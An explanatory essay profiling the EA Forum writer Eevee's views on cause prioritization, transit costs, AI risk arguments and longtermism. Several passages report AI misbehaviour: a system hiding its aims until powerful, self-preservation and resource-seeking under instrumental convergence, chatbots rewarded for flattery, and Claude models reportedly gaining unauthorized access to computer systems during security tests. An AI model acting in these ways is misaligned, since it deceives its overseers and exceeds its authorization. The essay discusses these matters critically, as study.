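# Eevee (BrownHairedEevee) on the EA Forum: cause prioritization, AI risk and AI policy

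## Who Eevee is and how she compares causes

Eevee, also known as BrownHairedEevee, is a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is the main discussion site for effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Eevee's profile lists 117 posts from April 2019 to October 2025, on artificial intelligence, farmed and wild animals, global development, housing, public transit, voting systems and how to give money away. She writes there that her interests "change over time", and the topics of her posts have changed too.

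About half of the titles are questions, which are poor evidence of what Eevee believes. Many of the rest are link posts, which share material from elsewhere, such as a TED talk, several podcast episodes and a comedian's segment on food safety. A few link to her own blog, where she argues for her own views. The richest source for her views is *BrownHairedEevee's Quick takes* (2019), a page of informal notes that she opened in October 2019 and was still adding to in May 2024. Most of the notes are short, but some run to several paragraphs with footnotes.

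In effective altruism, cause prioritization means comparing whole problems, such as poverty or AI risk, to decide which deserves the next dollar or hour. The usual criteria, listed on the EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* page, are importance or scope (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how much good extra effort would do). Eevee applied these criteria to city buses in February 2020. Better buses would raise cities' output, help low-income residents and cut emissions. Few people think highly of buses, so few work on them. She thought improving them depends mostly on how cities govern them. She concluded only that buses "could be a plausible Cause X", the movement's name for a great cause it has so far overlooked.

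Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. It draws attention to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Many longtermists rank AI as the top existential risk, a ranking that Eevee questioned in 2020. They are concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do, and about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it.

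### Her moral starting points

In *What I believe, part 1*, Eevee (2021) argued that total utilitarianism is "closest to the correct ethical theory". A total utilitarian wants to maximize the total welfare of all beings that count morally, and Eevee took welfare to be pleasure minus suffering. In her view, chickens and cattle count because they feel pleasure and pain. She thought that autonomous robots do not count, but that they could still be moral agents because they reason about the effects of their actions.

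Her argument starts from a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls made famous, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who in it they will be. The economist John Harsanyi held that such people would pick the society with the highest average utility. Eevee added that the choosers also don't know whether they will be born. Suppose there are N possible people, of whom n come to exist, with average utility a. Each chooser's expected utility is (n/N) × a, which is total utility divided by N. Since N is fixed, each chooser's best option is the society with the highest total utility. This step works only if the choosers include people who will never exist and if never existing counts as zero utility. Someone who rejects total utilitarianism will probably reject these assumptions.

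A commenter, RogerAckroyd, raised two other difficulties. The first was that any utilities people use in practice are made up, especially for animals, so it's unclear that calculating with them is better than not calculating. The second was that if there is any chance that sentient life lasts forever, the sums of pleasure and pain become infinite and give no guidance. The first difficulty also applies to most of Eevee's later tools.

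By March 2021 she was less sure what welfare is. In a quick take on freedom, she wondered what effective altruism would look like if it maximized freedom for everyone who counts morally. She thought it would look mostly the same, since giving cash to the poor widens their choices as well as making them happier. But it would not force anyone into an experience machine, a device that gives its user a pleasant illusion of a life, and it would keep humanity's options open for as long as possible. A reader replied that this sounded like preference utilitarianism, which aims to maximize the satisfaction of preferences rather than good feeling. Eevee answered that she was "still undecided between hedonic and preference utilitarianism", and that thinking about freedom had made her lean toward the latter.

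Her politics fit this. In the January essay, she called herself a social liberal who favored liberal democracy and nearly free markets, with government stepping in to reduce inequality and provide public goods. A few weeks earlier, she had taken notes on Adam Gopnik's book *A Thousand Small Sanities*. She liked its idea of liberalism as piecemeal reform that keeps extending moral concern to more groups, and added that liberal societies had barely begun to treat immigrants, the global poor and animals better.

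### Growth, duration and the value of a dollar

None of this ranks poverty against factory farming. For that Eevee has tried out several rough measures, usually one per note.

In *Tentative thoughts on "problem stickiness"* (March 2020), Eevee compared problems by their expected growth rate. She reasoned that over fifty years or more, it makes sense to work on problems that will grow if nobody intervenes and leave alone those that will go away by themselves. The poverty rate has fallen for 200 years, and she expected it to keep falling, barring a catastrophe such as a third world war. Farmed animal suffering has grown as more people eat meat and dairy, and she expected that to continue at least until alternative proteins can compete. This difference shifted her priorities from poverty toward farmed animals.

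How fast a problem is growing matters, but perhaps less than she implied. If two problems are equally bad today, and one grows by 1% a year while the other shrinks by 3%, the growing one does about two and a half times as much total harm over fifty years. A charity working on the shrinking problem could make up for that difference by being three times as effective. Her two examples also aren't directly comparable, because one measures the *share* of people who are poor and the other the *number* who eat meat. She partly recognized this, and ended by wondering whether absolute growth or growth relative to population matters more. The two trends are also linked, because people who escape poverty tend to eat more meat, which Forum users call the meat eater problem. In April 2024, commenting under defun's *Quick takes*, Eevee wrote that the problem was worth discussing but that "poverty reduction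 isn't to blame for farmed animal suffering".

A year after the stickiness note, she tried using duration to compare causes. *Quality-adjusted civilization years* (April 2021) defines a disaster's burden as the fraction of civilization's quality lost multiplied by the number of years the loss lasts. The inputs in these examples are illustrative, not estimates. If COVID-19 halved the quality of civilization for two years, its burden would be 0.5 × 2 = 1. If climate change cut quality by 80% for 200 years, its burden would be 0.8 × 200 = 160. She added that an existential catastrophe would have a "near-infinite" burden.

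At that point the measure stops being useful, since any chance of a near-infinite loss outweighs everything else. Using a probability and a finite future fixes this. A 1% chance of losing a thousand years of civilization is an expected loss of 10 units, far below her climate case, while a 1% chance of losing a million years is an expected loss of 10,000. So whether extinction outranks climate change depends on how long civilization would otherwise last. In the January essay Eevee had hoped for "thousands, if not millions, of years", and extinction ranks below climate change at the low end of that range and above it at the high end. A total utilitarian should also consider how many people are alive each year, which the measure leaves out.

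Her note on the utility of money (February 2022) has firmer foundations, because economists have used the formula for a long time. EA discussions often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good. Eevee pointed out that this is one case of a wider family:

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η)

Here c is consumption and η (eta) sets how fast the value of extra money falls as consumption rises. With η = 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. As η approaches 1, the formula approaches the logarithm of c. When η is above 1, utility approaches a ceiling as c grows; for example, at η = 2, utility is 1 − 1/c. A dollar given to someone with k times the baseline income is worth (1/k)^η times as much as a dollar at the baseline. Eevee cited an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the finding that η is between 1 and 2 for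 most people. So if the people who receive cash from the charity GiveDirectly are 100 times poorer than the average American, a dollar does 100 to 10,000 times as much good for them as for the average American.

This hundredfold range matters for real decisions. Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to donors, gives an example in *We should value income doublings equally across time and place*. At η = 1, a doubling of income counts equally everywhere. With the η implied by its own discount rate, Founders Pledge calculated that a doubling in Malawi would be worth 3.4 times as much as one in Kenya and 75 times as much as one in the United States. One reader of Eevee's note complained about the equations. Another observed that they describe only smooth curves, so they cannot represent a project that achieves nothing until it is fully funded.

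### Picking a cause at random

All of these measures need inputs, and in March 2021 Eevee doubted that hers were good enough. She had come back to the movement with 23 causes on her mind. At the time, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, listed at least 17 little-explored causes that might be as pressing as its top picks. Philosophers speak of cluelessness when nobody can foresee the long-run effects of an act well enough to compare it with the alternatives. If people are clueless in this sense, she suggested, they might as well choose from the list "at random". She used the phrase loosely, to mean choosing a neglected cause that appealed to her and suited her skills.

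Her main analogy is the quantilizing agent, an idea from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment. Such an agent picks at random from the top x% of its possible actions instead of always taking the best one. This is meant to limit the damage when the agent's measure of "best" has errors in it, since an agent that pushes hard on a faulty measure tends to choose actions that the measure gets wrong. But a quantilizer needs a ranking good enough to find the top x%, which a clueless altruist lacks. Eevee also mentioned a cat that beat professional investment managers in a 2013 stock-picking contest by throwing a toy at a dartboard. A random stock pick can do about as well as a considered one because share prices already reflect much of what traders know. Charitable causes have no similar mechanism, or there would be no neglected causes to find. Her last comparison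 was with random projection, a way of compressing data that keeps most of the information because each new coordinate mixes all the old ones, whereas picking one cause discards the others.

She herself called the idea "inherently icky" because it ignores what people do know about scale. A milder version is still reasonable, in which interest and skill are fair tie-breakers when the gap between two causes is smaller than the error in the estimates. *EAs underestimate uncertainty in cause prioritisation* argues similarly that people across the movement should spread their careers over more causes, because 80,000 Hours had warned that some of its scores could easily be off by a couple of points, enough to put factory farming level with AI. One reply noted that if people keep mixing a little randomness into the ranking for every doubt, and then a little more for doubts about the result, all causes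 eventually come out equal.

### The New York subway

Eevee's most detailed estimate is about public transit. In *Back-of-the-envelope calculations for improving efficiency of public transit spending* (August 2021), she started from Uday Schultz's claim that New York's subway agency could save $1.3 billion a year by cutting its facility maintenance costs to the national average. A saving that recurs forever is worth the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, so at a 6% rate this one is worth $1.3 billion/0.06, or $21.7 billion today. A $21.7 million campaign that achieved this would return 1,000 times its cost.

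The ratio of 1,000 comes from Eevee's choice of a budget one thousandth the size of the benefit, not from an estimate of what a campaign would cost. She also assumed that the campaign would succeed, though she noted that contractors and unions might block some of the reforms. With a 1% chance of success, the expected return would be 10 times the cost. Some of the savings might also have happened without a campaign. Streetsblog NYC's *Hey Sec Duffy DOGE should learn cost saving from the MTA* (2025), an admiring piece about the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, reports that the agency exceeded a state order to save $400 million a year and expected to save $500 million in 2025. Those savings are across the whole operating budget, so they may overlap little with Schultz's figure. But if a campaign only brings the $1.3 billion forward by five years, its benefit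 falls from $21.7 billion to about $5.5 billion.

Her note on the utility of money implies a larger downward correction. The savings go to New York's taxpayers and riders, and the estimate gives a dollar the same value no matter who receives it. The table assumes that these taxpayers and riders are 100 times richer than the people GiveDirectly helps, and compares a dollar spent on the campaign with a dollar given to one of those people.

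| Chance of success | Savings per campaign dollar | Value relative to cash, η = 1 | Value relative to cash, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | 10 times | 0.1 times |
| 1% | $10 | 0.1 times | 0.001 times |

At η = 1, the campaign needs a 10% chance of success to match cash, and at η = 2 it does worse than cash even if success is certain. Many subway riders are poorer than the average American, so the true gap is probably narrower, but it would have to be much narrower to restore anything close to the original figure.

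The same note estimates how much New York could save on subway construction. The city still had to build 10.8 km of the Second Avenue Subway, at an expected $12.55 billion, or $1.16 billion per kilometer. Spain builds a kilometer of tunnel for about $80 million on average. Eevee estimated that building at Spanish cost would save $18.9 billion, which is more than the whole remaining budget, because she expected overruns. The next phase alone would cost $6 billion for 2.4 km, or $2.5 billion per kilometer, so she averaged the two rates and assumed $1.83 billion. That counts the next phase twice, since it is part of the 10.8 km. At the budgeted cost, the saving is about $11.7 billion. It was still reasonable to expect overruns, because the budget left $6.55 billion for the last 8.4 km, or about $780 million per kilometer, roughly half the first phase's rate.

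By July 2024, in *Public transit advocacy as an effective cause area*, she had dropped the return multiple and based her case on economic growth. Open Philanthropy, a large EA-aligned funder, was already funding work on land use reform, which lets cities build more housing. Eevee argued that adding housing alone would cause congestion that would cancel much of the gain. She cited an estimate from the Transit Costs Project, a research group that studies why some cities pay so much for subways, that more housing in expensive cities would add 1.4% to GDP, while housing and rapid transit together would add 10–13%. (She gives the larger gain as $2.5–3.3 billion a year, which must be a slip for trillion.) The remedies for high transit costs are more design expertise inside the agencies, standard station designs, and no caverns twice as long as the station. Hardly any group was campaigning for them,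 and she hoped that lower costs might win over people who oppose giving the MTA more money.

She had also softened her benchmark from Spain's $80 million per kilometer to $360 million, which she said cities such as Boston, Istanbul and Barcelona regularly stay under. A commenter objected that Boston hasn't built a subway in decades; it had finished a light rail extension along an existing right of way, 12 years late. Others asked whether bike lanes or buses would be cheaper and quicker, which was close to Eevee's own view of buses in 2020. One reply was that buses don't scale to very large numbers of passengers. The most useful comment was about labor, which the Transit Costs Project found makes up 40–60% of construction costs in New York and 20–30% in Italy, Sweden and Turkey. Reducing New York's labor share to theirs would cut total costs by a factor of about 1.5. It would also mean a fight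 over staffing rules and union agreements, which counts against Eevee's expectation that transit would be about as tractable as housing and have a broader coalition, including more of the progressive left.

Evidence for the link between transit and housing is suggestive. Transit Costs Project's *ABB Presentation* proposes new lines partly for the housing they would bring, and points to two New York districts that produced about a quarter of the city's new homes from 2010 to 2020. But downtown Brooklyn already had its subways, and the change there was in zoning. NBER's *Who Pays and Who Benefits from Public Infrastructure Projects* (2020), a summary of work by Arpit Gupta and colleagues, reports that the $4.5 billion first phase of the Second Avenue line raised property values by more than $7 billion, of which the public recovered only a fraction. The line may have been worth building even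 at New York prices, with much of the benefit going to nearby property owners.

The overbuilding that Eevee complained of has continued since her post. Pedestrian Observations' *A Better Billion and the Cost Model versus the 125th Street Subway* (2026) criticizes the stations planned for the 125th Street extension for still having full-length mezzanines, which New York has habitually built since the 1930s and which add a good deal to the cost of digging while doing little for passengers.

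## Her early doubts about the case for AI risk

In 2020 and 2021, before she changed her mind in 2022, Eevee agreed that AI deserved attention but doubted the usual reasons given for it. In her early notes on AI, as in her notes on buses and subways, she cared most about institutions and costs.

### Technology as part of society

In February 2020, in *BrownHairedEevee's Quick takes*, she wrote that she wasn't convinced AGI would be desirable, or that AI was necessarily progressing toward it. She argued that social, economic and political factors would shape what people built. But AI already had large good and bad effects, and she thought it very likely that its capabilities would grow and amplify them. She concluded that its long-term consequences deserved attention even if AGI was never built. This argument has the advantage of not depending on a forecast about AGI, but it would apply to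 almost any powerful technology, so it gives no reason to rank AI above the others.

In September she called her view social constructivism, by which she meant that technology is part of society, not an outside force acting on it. For example, genetic engineering may make it possible to edit human genes, but culture and institutions will determine how people use it. She thought AI systems were unusual because they pursue goals, so the people who choose those goals build values into them, and because they act more independently than most tools. She still considered them products of society and was "moderately optimistic" about them. She reasoned that people choose technologies that meet their needs, so most do more good than harm.

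That reasoning works best when the people who choose a technology also bear its costs. Factory farming, one of Eevee's main concerns, meets a human need very well, but animals bear the costs. Her point about values also assumes that a system ends up with the goals its developers chose, which alignment researchers doubt.

She did name two ways automation could go wrong. AI might push workers into less productive jobs, or out of work, while the owners of AI-powered firms grew rich. Or it might take over most of the tasks of governing, so that society drifted away from what people wanted.

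In July 2020 she had also warned against the lump of labor fallacy, the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over is lost to people. Automation has historically made economies larger and created more work. She added that machines might do the new work too. If the amount of work grew tenfold and AI did 95% of it, people would have half as much as before. A reader, Hauke Hillebrandt, pointed her to a paper that found no sign of unusual automation so far.

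By September she doubted that everyone would always have a comparative advantage, meaning something they do at a lower opportunity cost than the alternative. Economists would reply that nearly everyone has one, even someone who is worse at every task. But that doesn't resolve her worry, because a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage.

### The paperclip argument

Much of Eevee's skepticism came from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, who had criticized the classic arguments for AI risk in a podcast interview. After hearing it in July 2020, she wrote that AI's place as the top existential risk was not "necessarily warranted". She found it more plausible that AI would develop as a collection of specialized services than as a single superintelligent agent, but she hadn't read enough to say whether that would make AI less dangerous.

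The best-known classic argument is about paperclips. Someone gives a very capable AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it takes apart ships and people for their iron. Eevee accepted this argument in March 2020 and added to it. While playing *Universal Paperclips*, a game based on it, she realized that telling the AI to maximize profit instead wouldn't help. The AI wouldn't need human customers, because it could sell its paperclips to a second AI that melted them down and sold back the wire, and the two could trade forever on free sunlight.

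In January 2021 she shared a rebuttal from someone she didn't name, who thought the alignment problem was a joke. She didn't know whether she endorsed it, but found it "quite convincing". The person argued that language models pick up human norms along with human language, so a system that learned the word "maximize" from ordinary text would interpret it as people do, with common-sense limits. Eevee added that a system must turn a spoken command into a plan, and that few commands call for a plan that maximizes anything.

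She connected this to what Garfinkel calls the process orthogonality thesis. The ordinary orthogonality thesis is that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The process version is that developers give a system its abilities and its goals through separate processes. If so, they could make a system extremely capable and still get its goals wrong. The two processes are harder to separate if a system learns what iron is for and what people want from the same text.

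Garfinkel's example is a house-cleaning robot. Nobody can write down a formula for a well-cleaned house, and a robot that only minimized dust would behave badly. There isn't enough data to train the robot by imitation, and existing ways of learning from people's preferences probably aren't good enough. Garfinkel thinks it more natural to conclude that companies won't have capable cleaning robots until alignment techniques improve than that they'll build powerful and destructive dust minimizers in the meantime.

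Eevee concluded that process orthogonality was less likely to hold for real systems than she would have assumed, and so the alignment problem "as originally conceived" was less likely to arise. She gave no numerical estimate. She still worried in particular about failures among many AI systems serving many people, a concern she had come across in an interview with the researcher Andrew Critch. A company has a commercial reason to make its AI serve its customer well, but less reason to check how that AI behaves among many other AIs. The systems could therefore cause a disaster together even if each did what its owner wanted.

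Two readers thought the rebuttal missed the point. G Gordon Worley III replied that "maximize paperclips" stands for whatever objective the developers have built in, not a spoken instruction, so the problem would remain even if the system understood English perfectly. Neel Nanda made the more important point that the AI in the story already knows people would object, since it can predict that they would try to stop it. The hard part is making it care. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could write about human wishes, but its training had rewarded only plausible text.

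Nanda conceded that the paperclip story was flawed, because nobody building AGI would choose such an obviously bad objective, and he hoped that language models would let people give an AI goals much as they give them to each other. He overstated his case when he said that everything AI systems do is maximizing an objective. Training selects for behavior that scores well on an objective, but the resulting system may not pursue that objective. This makes the gap between knowing what people want and caring about it harder to close, because developers can't infer a system's aims from its training objective.

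In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a Forum thread where Garfinkel took questions about the interview, a reader named Elliot raised a harder objection, that a system might seem aligned throughout training and show its real aims only once it was extremely powerful. Garfinkel replied that promising alignment techniques would have to produce murderous systems without anyone noticing a serious problem beforehand. He expected years of gradual progress and many training runs, in which failed attempts at deception would come to light early. He admitted that the risk would be higher if progress came in a sudden jump.

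Another questioner pointed out that if goals and abilities were closely linked, developers who knew which goals they wanted might still be able to build only systems with different ones. Garfinkel agreed that this was possible, but thought that the demand for useful systems would lead to better methods in time. Although he was the main source of Eevee's doubts, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1% to 1%, and considered that "more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern".

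### Reward modeling

Eevee returned to the subject in September 2021, after reading Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. She took its main proposal to be reward modeling, training an AI on a learned estimate of what people prefer instead of a hand-written goal. She thought this added more to AI's capabilities than to its safety. If nobody can write a good goal for a task, developers are unlikely to deploy a system with a bad one, but reward modeling lets them build a system that works. The argument is similar to the one about the house-cleaning robot, but its conclusion is less comforting, because progress on "alignment" then also brings powerful systems closer.

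She didn't think reward modeling would remove the danger, because even a system with well-specified goals would have reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, which help with almost any goal. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. On this point she conceded more than some critics do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defenses of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI will seek power and disempower humanity.

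Eevee also described two ways that reward modeling could fail. First, a reward model might be wrong in an unexpected and catastrophic way, so she suggested a shared library of open-source reward models to save developers from starting from scratch. Second, a company under economic pressure might cut corners, so she wanted reward models to be cheap to run.

A reader, steve2152, remembered Russell's book as more about inferring people's preferences from their behavior. He mainly objected to the idea that developers won't deploy what they can't make safe. By the same logic, he wrote, nobody would study pathogens whose escape would be catastrophic, yet pathogens have leaked from high-security laboratories for decades and the research goes on. The bad outcome doesn't happen every time, and a precaution can seem to work for a long time before it fails. Even an AI told to maximize the money in its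 programmer's bank account might do wonderful things for the programmer at first.

Eevee was right about the commercial incentive. AI companies later used learned estimates of human preferences to turn raw language models into helpful chatbots. But her argument works only if the faults are visible before deployment. People would notice on the first day that a robot knocks over vases, but they give good ratings to a chatbot that tells them what they like to hear. Steve2152's objection is strongest for faults like the chatbot's.

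### Whether firms would build AGI

Eevee's other doubts were economic. In *Does generality pay?* (2020), she asked whether one general AI system would be cheaper to develop and use than a set of specialized systems that did the same jobs equally well. Garfinkel had noted that specialized systems often perform better, as specialized workers and cells do. Eevee proposed testing this by comparing the cost of GPT-3 with the combined cost of the best specialized language systems. She added that GPT-3 might be preferable even if it cost slightly more, because people could give it instructions in plain English, even for tasks that no specialized system had been built to do.

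Garfinkel replied that he had never considered ease of use, and gave three more reasons why generality might be an advantage. The first was that data for a specific task can be scarce. There are too few Shakespearean sonnets to train a good sonnet writer on sonnets alone, so it helps to train on English in general first. A general system is also convenient for someone who doesn't know which tasks will come up, and it avoids the need to coordinate several systems. He added that AI might eventually become good enough at building and coordinating specialized systems to cancel the last two advantages.

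By June 2021 Eevee was arguing the other side, with four reasons why companies might not want to build AGI:

- Most companies that use machine learning need only simple models, and few can afford large ones.
- Making a model larger brings diminishing returns.
- Developers test software against the tasks it is meant for, and it is unclear how they would test a system meant for any task.
- AGI would have a huge opportunity cost. People have a comparative advantage in work such as planning, so most firms should hire people and buy technology that complements them.

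In her first reason, she overlooks the possibility that a few companies build general models and everyone else pays to use them. Her own point about plain English helps explain why that business has worked.

The second is correct about the statistic it describes. Researchers have found that a model's error on its training task falls as a power of its size. If the power is 0.1, an illustrative figure, each doubling in size cuts the error by about 7%. Starting from an error of 1, the first doubling removes 0.07 and the tenth less than 0.04. But small reductions in error can let a system complete much longer jobs. If every step of a job must succeed, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 69-step job about half the time. At 99.5%, it will finish a 138-step job about as often. Eevee allowed for something similar when she noted that the best search engine may earn a hundred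 times as much as the second best.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long skilled people take to do the tasks that models can complete. On its original plot, that time doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Any diminishing returns to model size haven't stopped progress on this measure.

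Her third and fourth reasons have held up better. Newsroom America also describes weaker results on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So people are still better at some of the work Eevee had in mind. Companies have built general systems even though they remain hard to test.

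AI companies also use their models to build better ones. According to Newsroom America, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it was open to several interpretations. If the figure is roughly right, the opportunity cost of building general AI is lower than Eevee thought, because each model speeds up research on the next as well as bringing in revenue to fund it.

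In April 2021 Eevee had put numbers on her economic doubts, giving a 10% chance to an AI winter, or collapse in research funding, "anytime soon". She gave 70% to an eventual "AI autumn", researcher Jeff Bigham's term for a shift away from human-level AI toward useful narrow applications. That left 20% for continued investment until AGI. The numbers add up to 100%, but the outcomes aren't mutually exclusive, since an early winter could be followed by an autumn. To improve her guesses, she listed financial questions, such as how long OpenAI and DeepMind would take to break even. They were the only labs she knew of that were trying to build AGI.

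Anthropic's accounts are a good test of those odds. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 2026, about twelve times that of a year earlier. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The net loss was $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge on convertible notes. The company has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

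Eevee was right that no AI winter was close. She gave a 70% chance of an AI autumn but set no deadline, so that forecast can't be proved wrong yet. However, companies have since moved the other way, toward more general systems and far larger budgets, and her 20% chance that investment would continue until AGI now looks much too low. A crash is still possible. If revenue stops growing, Anthropic's commitments will leave it owing a great deal of money for computers that its customers don't need.

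### Evidence of harm

People who worry about alignment often argue that misaligned systems already cause harm, for example that YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers. Eevee (2020), in *How strong is the evidence of unaligned AI systems causing harm?*, noted that a study had found no such effect, and that critics had faulted it for not following individual, logged-in users. The Center for Humane Technology kept a "Ledger of Harms", but she was concerned that it selected for studies that found harm. She wanted a formal meta-analysis that also included negative results.

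Buck, a Forum user, answered that he had found the evidence at most slightly convincing. He added that harms from current systems weren't a good argument about much more powerful ones anyway. A recommendation system that promotes extreme videos is keeping people watching, as it was built to do. That behavior doesn't show whether a capable agent would ignore its developers' wishes.

The evidence from 2026 bears more directly on that. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, and a separate one in testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from Anthropic, leaves out the British incident, which the company plans to assess later. In the incidents it covers, testers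 had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and a wider set of transcripts.

These cases answer part of Eevee's question, since they involve real systems and unauthorized actions, but they don't show how common such behavior is. The models were running without their usual safeguards, on tasks that called for hacking, and the false briefing makes it hard to tell recklessness from an honest mistake. A list of incidents also has the flaw she saw in the Ledger of Harms, because nobody reports the tests in which nothing happened. A rate of misconduct across many tests, including uneventful ones, would come closer to what she asked for.

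The incidents also count somewhat against the rebuttal she passed on in 2021. By that argument, Claude, as a language model, should have learned the ordinary limits on what a tester's instructions allow, but it still acted without authorization. It may have known the limits without caring about them, a gap Nanda described, or, where the briefing was false, simply made a mistake. Garfinkel can fairly say that the faults are showing up early, while they are still survivable, as he predicted. But his optimism also depends on how developers respond to these faults, and the laboratories steve2152 mentioned kept working after their leaks.

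## Longtermism, suffering risks and her change of mind about AI

In March 2022 Eevee was still asking the Forum whether transformative AI was the biggest existential risk. In July she published *Humanity's vast future and its implications for cause prioritization*, in which she called advanced AI "a major threat to the future". Most of the essay is about how many people are still to be born and what would help them most.

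### A very large future

Eevee started from a United Nations projection that world population will level off at about 11 billion, with 125 million births a year. Modern humans have existed for 200,000 years and the average mammal species lasts a million, so she assumed humanity has 800,000 years left. That gives 100 trillion future people, or 12,500 for each person alive now. If humanity lasts ten million years, the total passes a quadrillion, and settling other planets could raise it much further.

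She didn't give a probability for lasting that long. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) reaches the same 100 trillion as an expected value. It assumes ten billion people per century and only a 0.1% chance of surviving the billion years until Earth becomes uninhabitable. So the expected total can be large even if there is only a small chance of a very long future.

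Eevee concluded from this that trajectory changes, which are lasting changes in how good the world is, matter more than faster economic growth. She granted that growth makes a huge difference over a century. An economy becomes 7 times as large at 2% a year and 19 times as large at 3%. But she cited a calculation by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that 8,200 years of 2% growth would require several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. If the economy could never exceed, say, 1,000 times its present size, it would reach that size in about 350 years at 2% and 235 years at 3%. Faster growth would help people who live before the economy reaches its limit, but would make little difference to anyone who lives later.

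On this point she disagreed with the economist Tyler Cowen, whose book *Stubborn Attachments* ranks growth alongside existential risk and human rights as a long-term priority. She still saw one long-term reason to reduce poverty and inequality now: they may shape political institutions that later become hard to change.

### Suffering risks and AI

Eevee sorted trajectory changes into three kinds: lowering existential risk, lowering suffering risks (s-risks), and making a very good future more likely than a mediocre one. An s-risk is a risk of future suffering far greater than all the suffering that exists today. She gave four examples:

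- People take factory farming into space. Farmed animals already outnumber people by at least ten to one.
- People bring Earth's wildlife to other planets, and a vast number of wild animals suffer there.
- People make heavy use of AI systems or digital people that can feel pain. These could exist in enormous numbers, because creating them takes far fewer resources than raising an animal.
- A misaligned superintelligence causes suffering on a vast scale as a means to its goals.

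She tentatively chose s-risks as her focus because they are far more neglected than existential risk in general, but neglectedness is only one of the three criteria she had applied to buses in 2020. It is easy to accept that s-risks would be large in scale, but she said almost nothing about how to reduce them. Her categories can also conflict. Three of the four examples of s-risks can happen only if people survive, so preventing extinction makes them more likely. A total utilitarian can accept this if the good in the future will outweigh the bad, but Eevee didn't argue that it would.

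*Beyond Existential Risk* supports her third category, improving a future that would otherwise be mediocre. The paper disputes the assumption that nearly every future will be either close to the best possible or close to worthless. One reason is that different groups may divide up the future's resources and use them differently. It also argues that values and institutions could become locked in during this century, so improvements made now would last.

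Two of Eevee's four s-risks involve AI directly, and she repeated the concern that a misaligned AGI could kill everyone out of indifference. She wrote that she had been skeptical that AI safety was the most pressing issue but was "starting to come around", though she still thought there could be more important causes.

She didn't revisit her earlier arguments about comparative advantage or about language models absorbing human norms, and nothing in the essay refutes them. Her new argument is about how much is at stake. In January 2021 she had thought that autonomous robots don't count morally, but an AI that can feel pain would count by her own test, and there could be a great many such AIs. She still cared about neglectedness. In March 2021 she had written that she put less emphasis on AI safety because it didn't seem short of computer scientists, but few people in the field worked on s-risks.

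### Ranking causes by how fast their benefits grow

Two months before the essay, she had tried to rank trajectory changes mathematically by comparing how fast the benefits of working on problems grow. Her stickiness note had compared how fast the problems themselves grow. She used big O notation, a computer science notation for how fast a quantity grows, ignoring constant factors.

She assumed that on Earth population grows in proportion to time, t. GDP per person grows exponentially, but welfare rises with its logarithm, so average welfare also grows in proportion to t. Total welfare therefore grows as t². If people expand into space, they can fill a volume that grows as t³, and total welfare grows as t⁴. So making space settlement go well looked more important to her than faster growth on Earth. (By July she was assuming that population levels off and growth ends, which would eventually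 leave welfare on Earth flat.)

Existential risk complicates the ranking. If the chance of catastrophe is r per year, civilization survives t years with probability (1 − r)^t. Eevee noted that this probability eventually brings the expected value of any trajectory change close to zero, but she still thought switching to a faster-growing trajectory might matter more than reducing risk on the existing one.

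The following check of her argument is not in her note. Take a benefit that grows as t^n and add it up over all future years, weighting each year by the chance that civilization survives to see it. For small r, the total is approximately

n!/r^(n+1)

Permanently halving r multiplies this by 2^(n+1), which is 4 for a linear benefit (n = 1) and 32 for a quartic one (n = 4). So reducing risk and improving the trajectory each make the other more valuable, though Eevee compared them as alternatives.

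The weighted benefit peaks after about n/r years. If r is 0.2% a year, or about 18% a century, a linear benefit peaks after 500 years and a quartic one after 2,000. At that level of risk, civilization has less than a 2% chance of lasting 2,000 years. People would also need to be spreading between the stars well before then, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away.

### Thorstad's objections

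Halving the risk forever is much harder than halving it for a century. In July 2023 Eevee shared two essays about this by David Thorstad, the philosopher who later criticized instrumental convergence.

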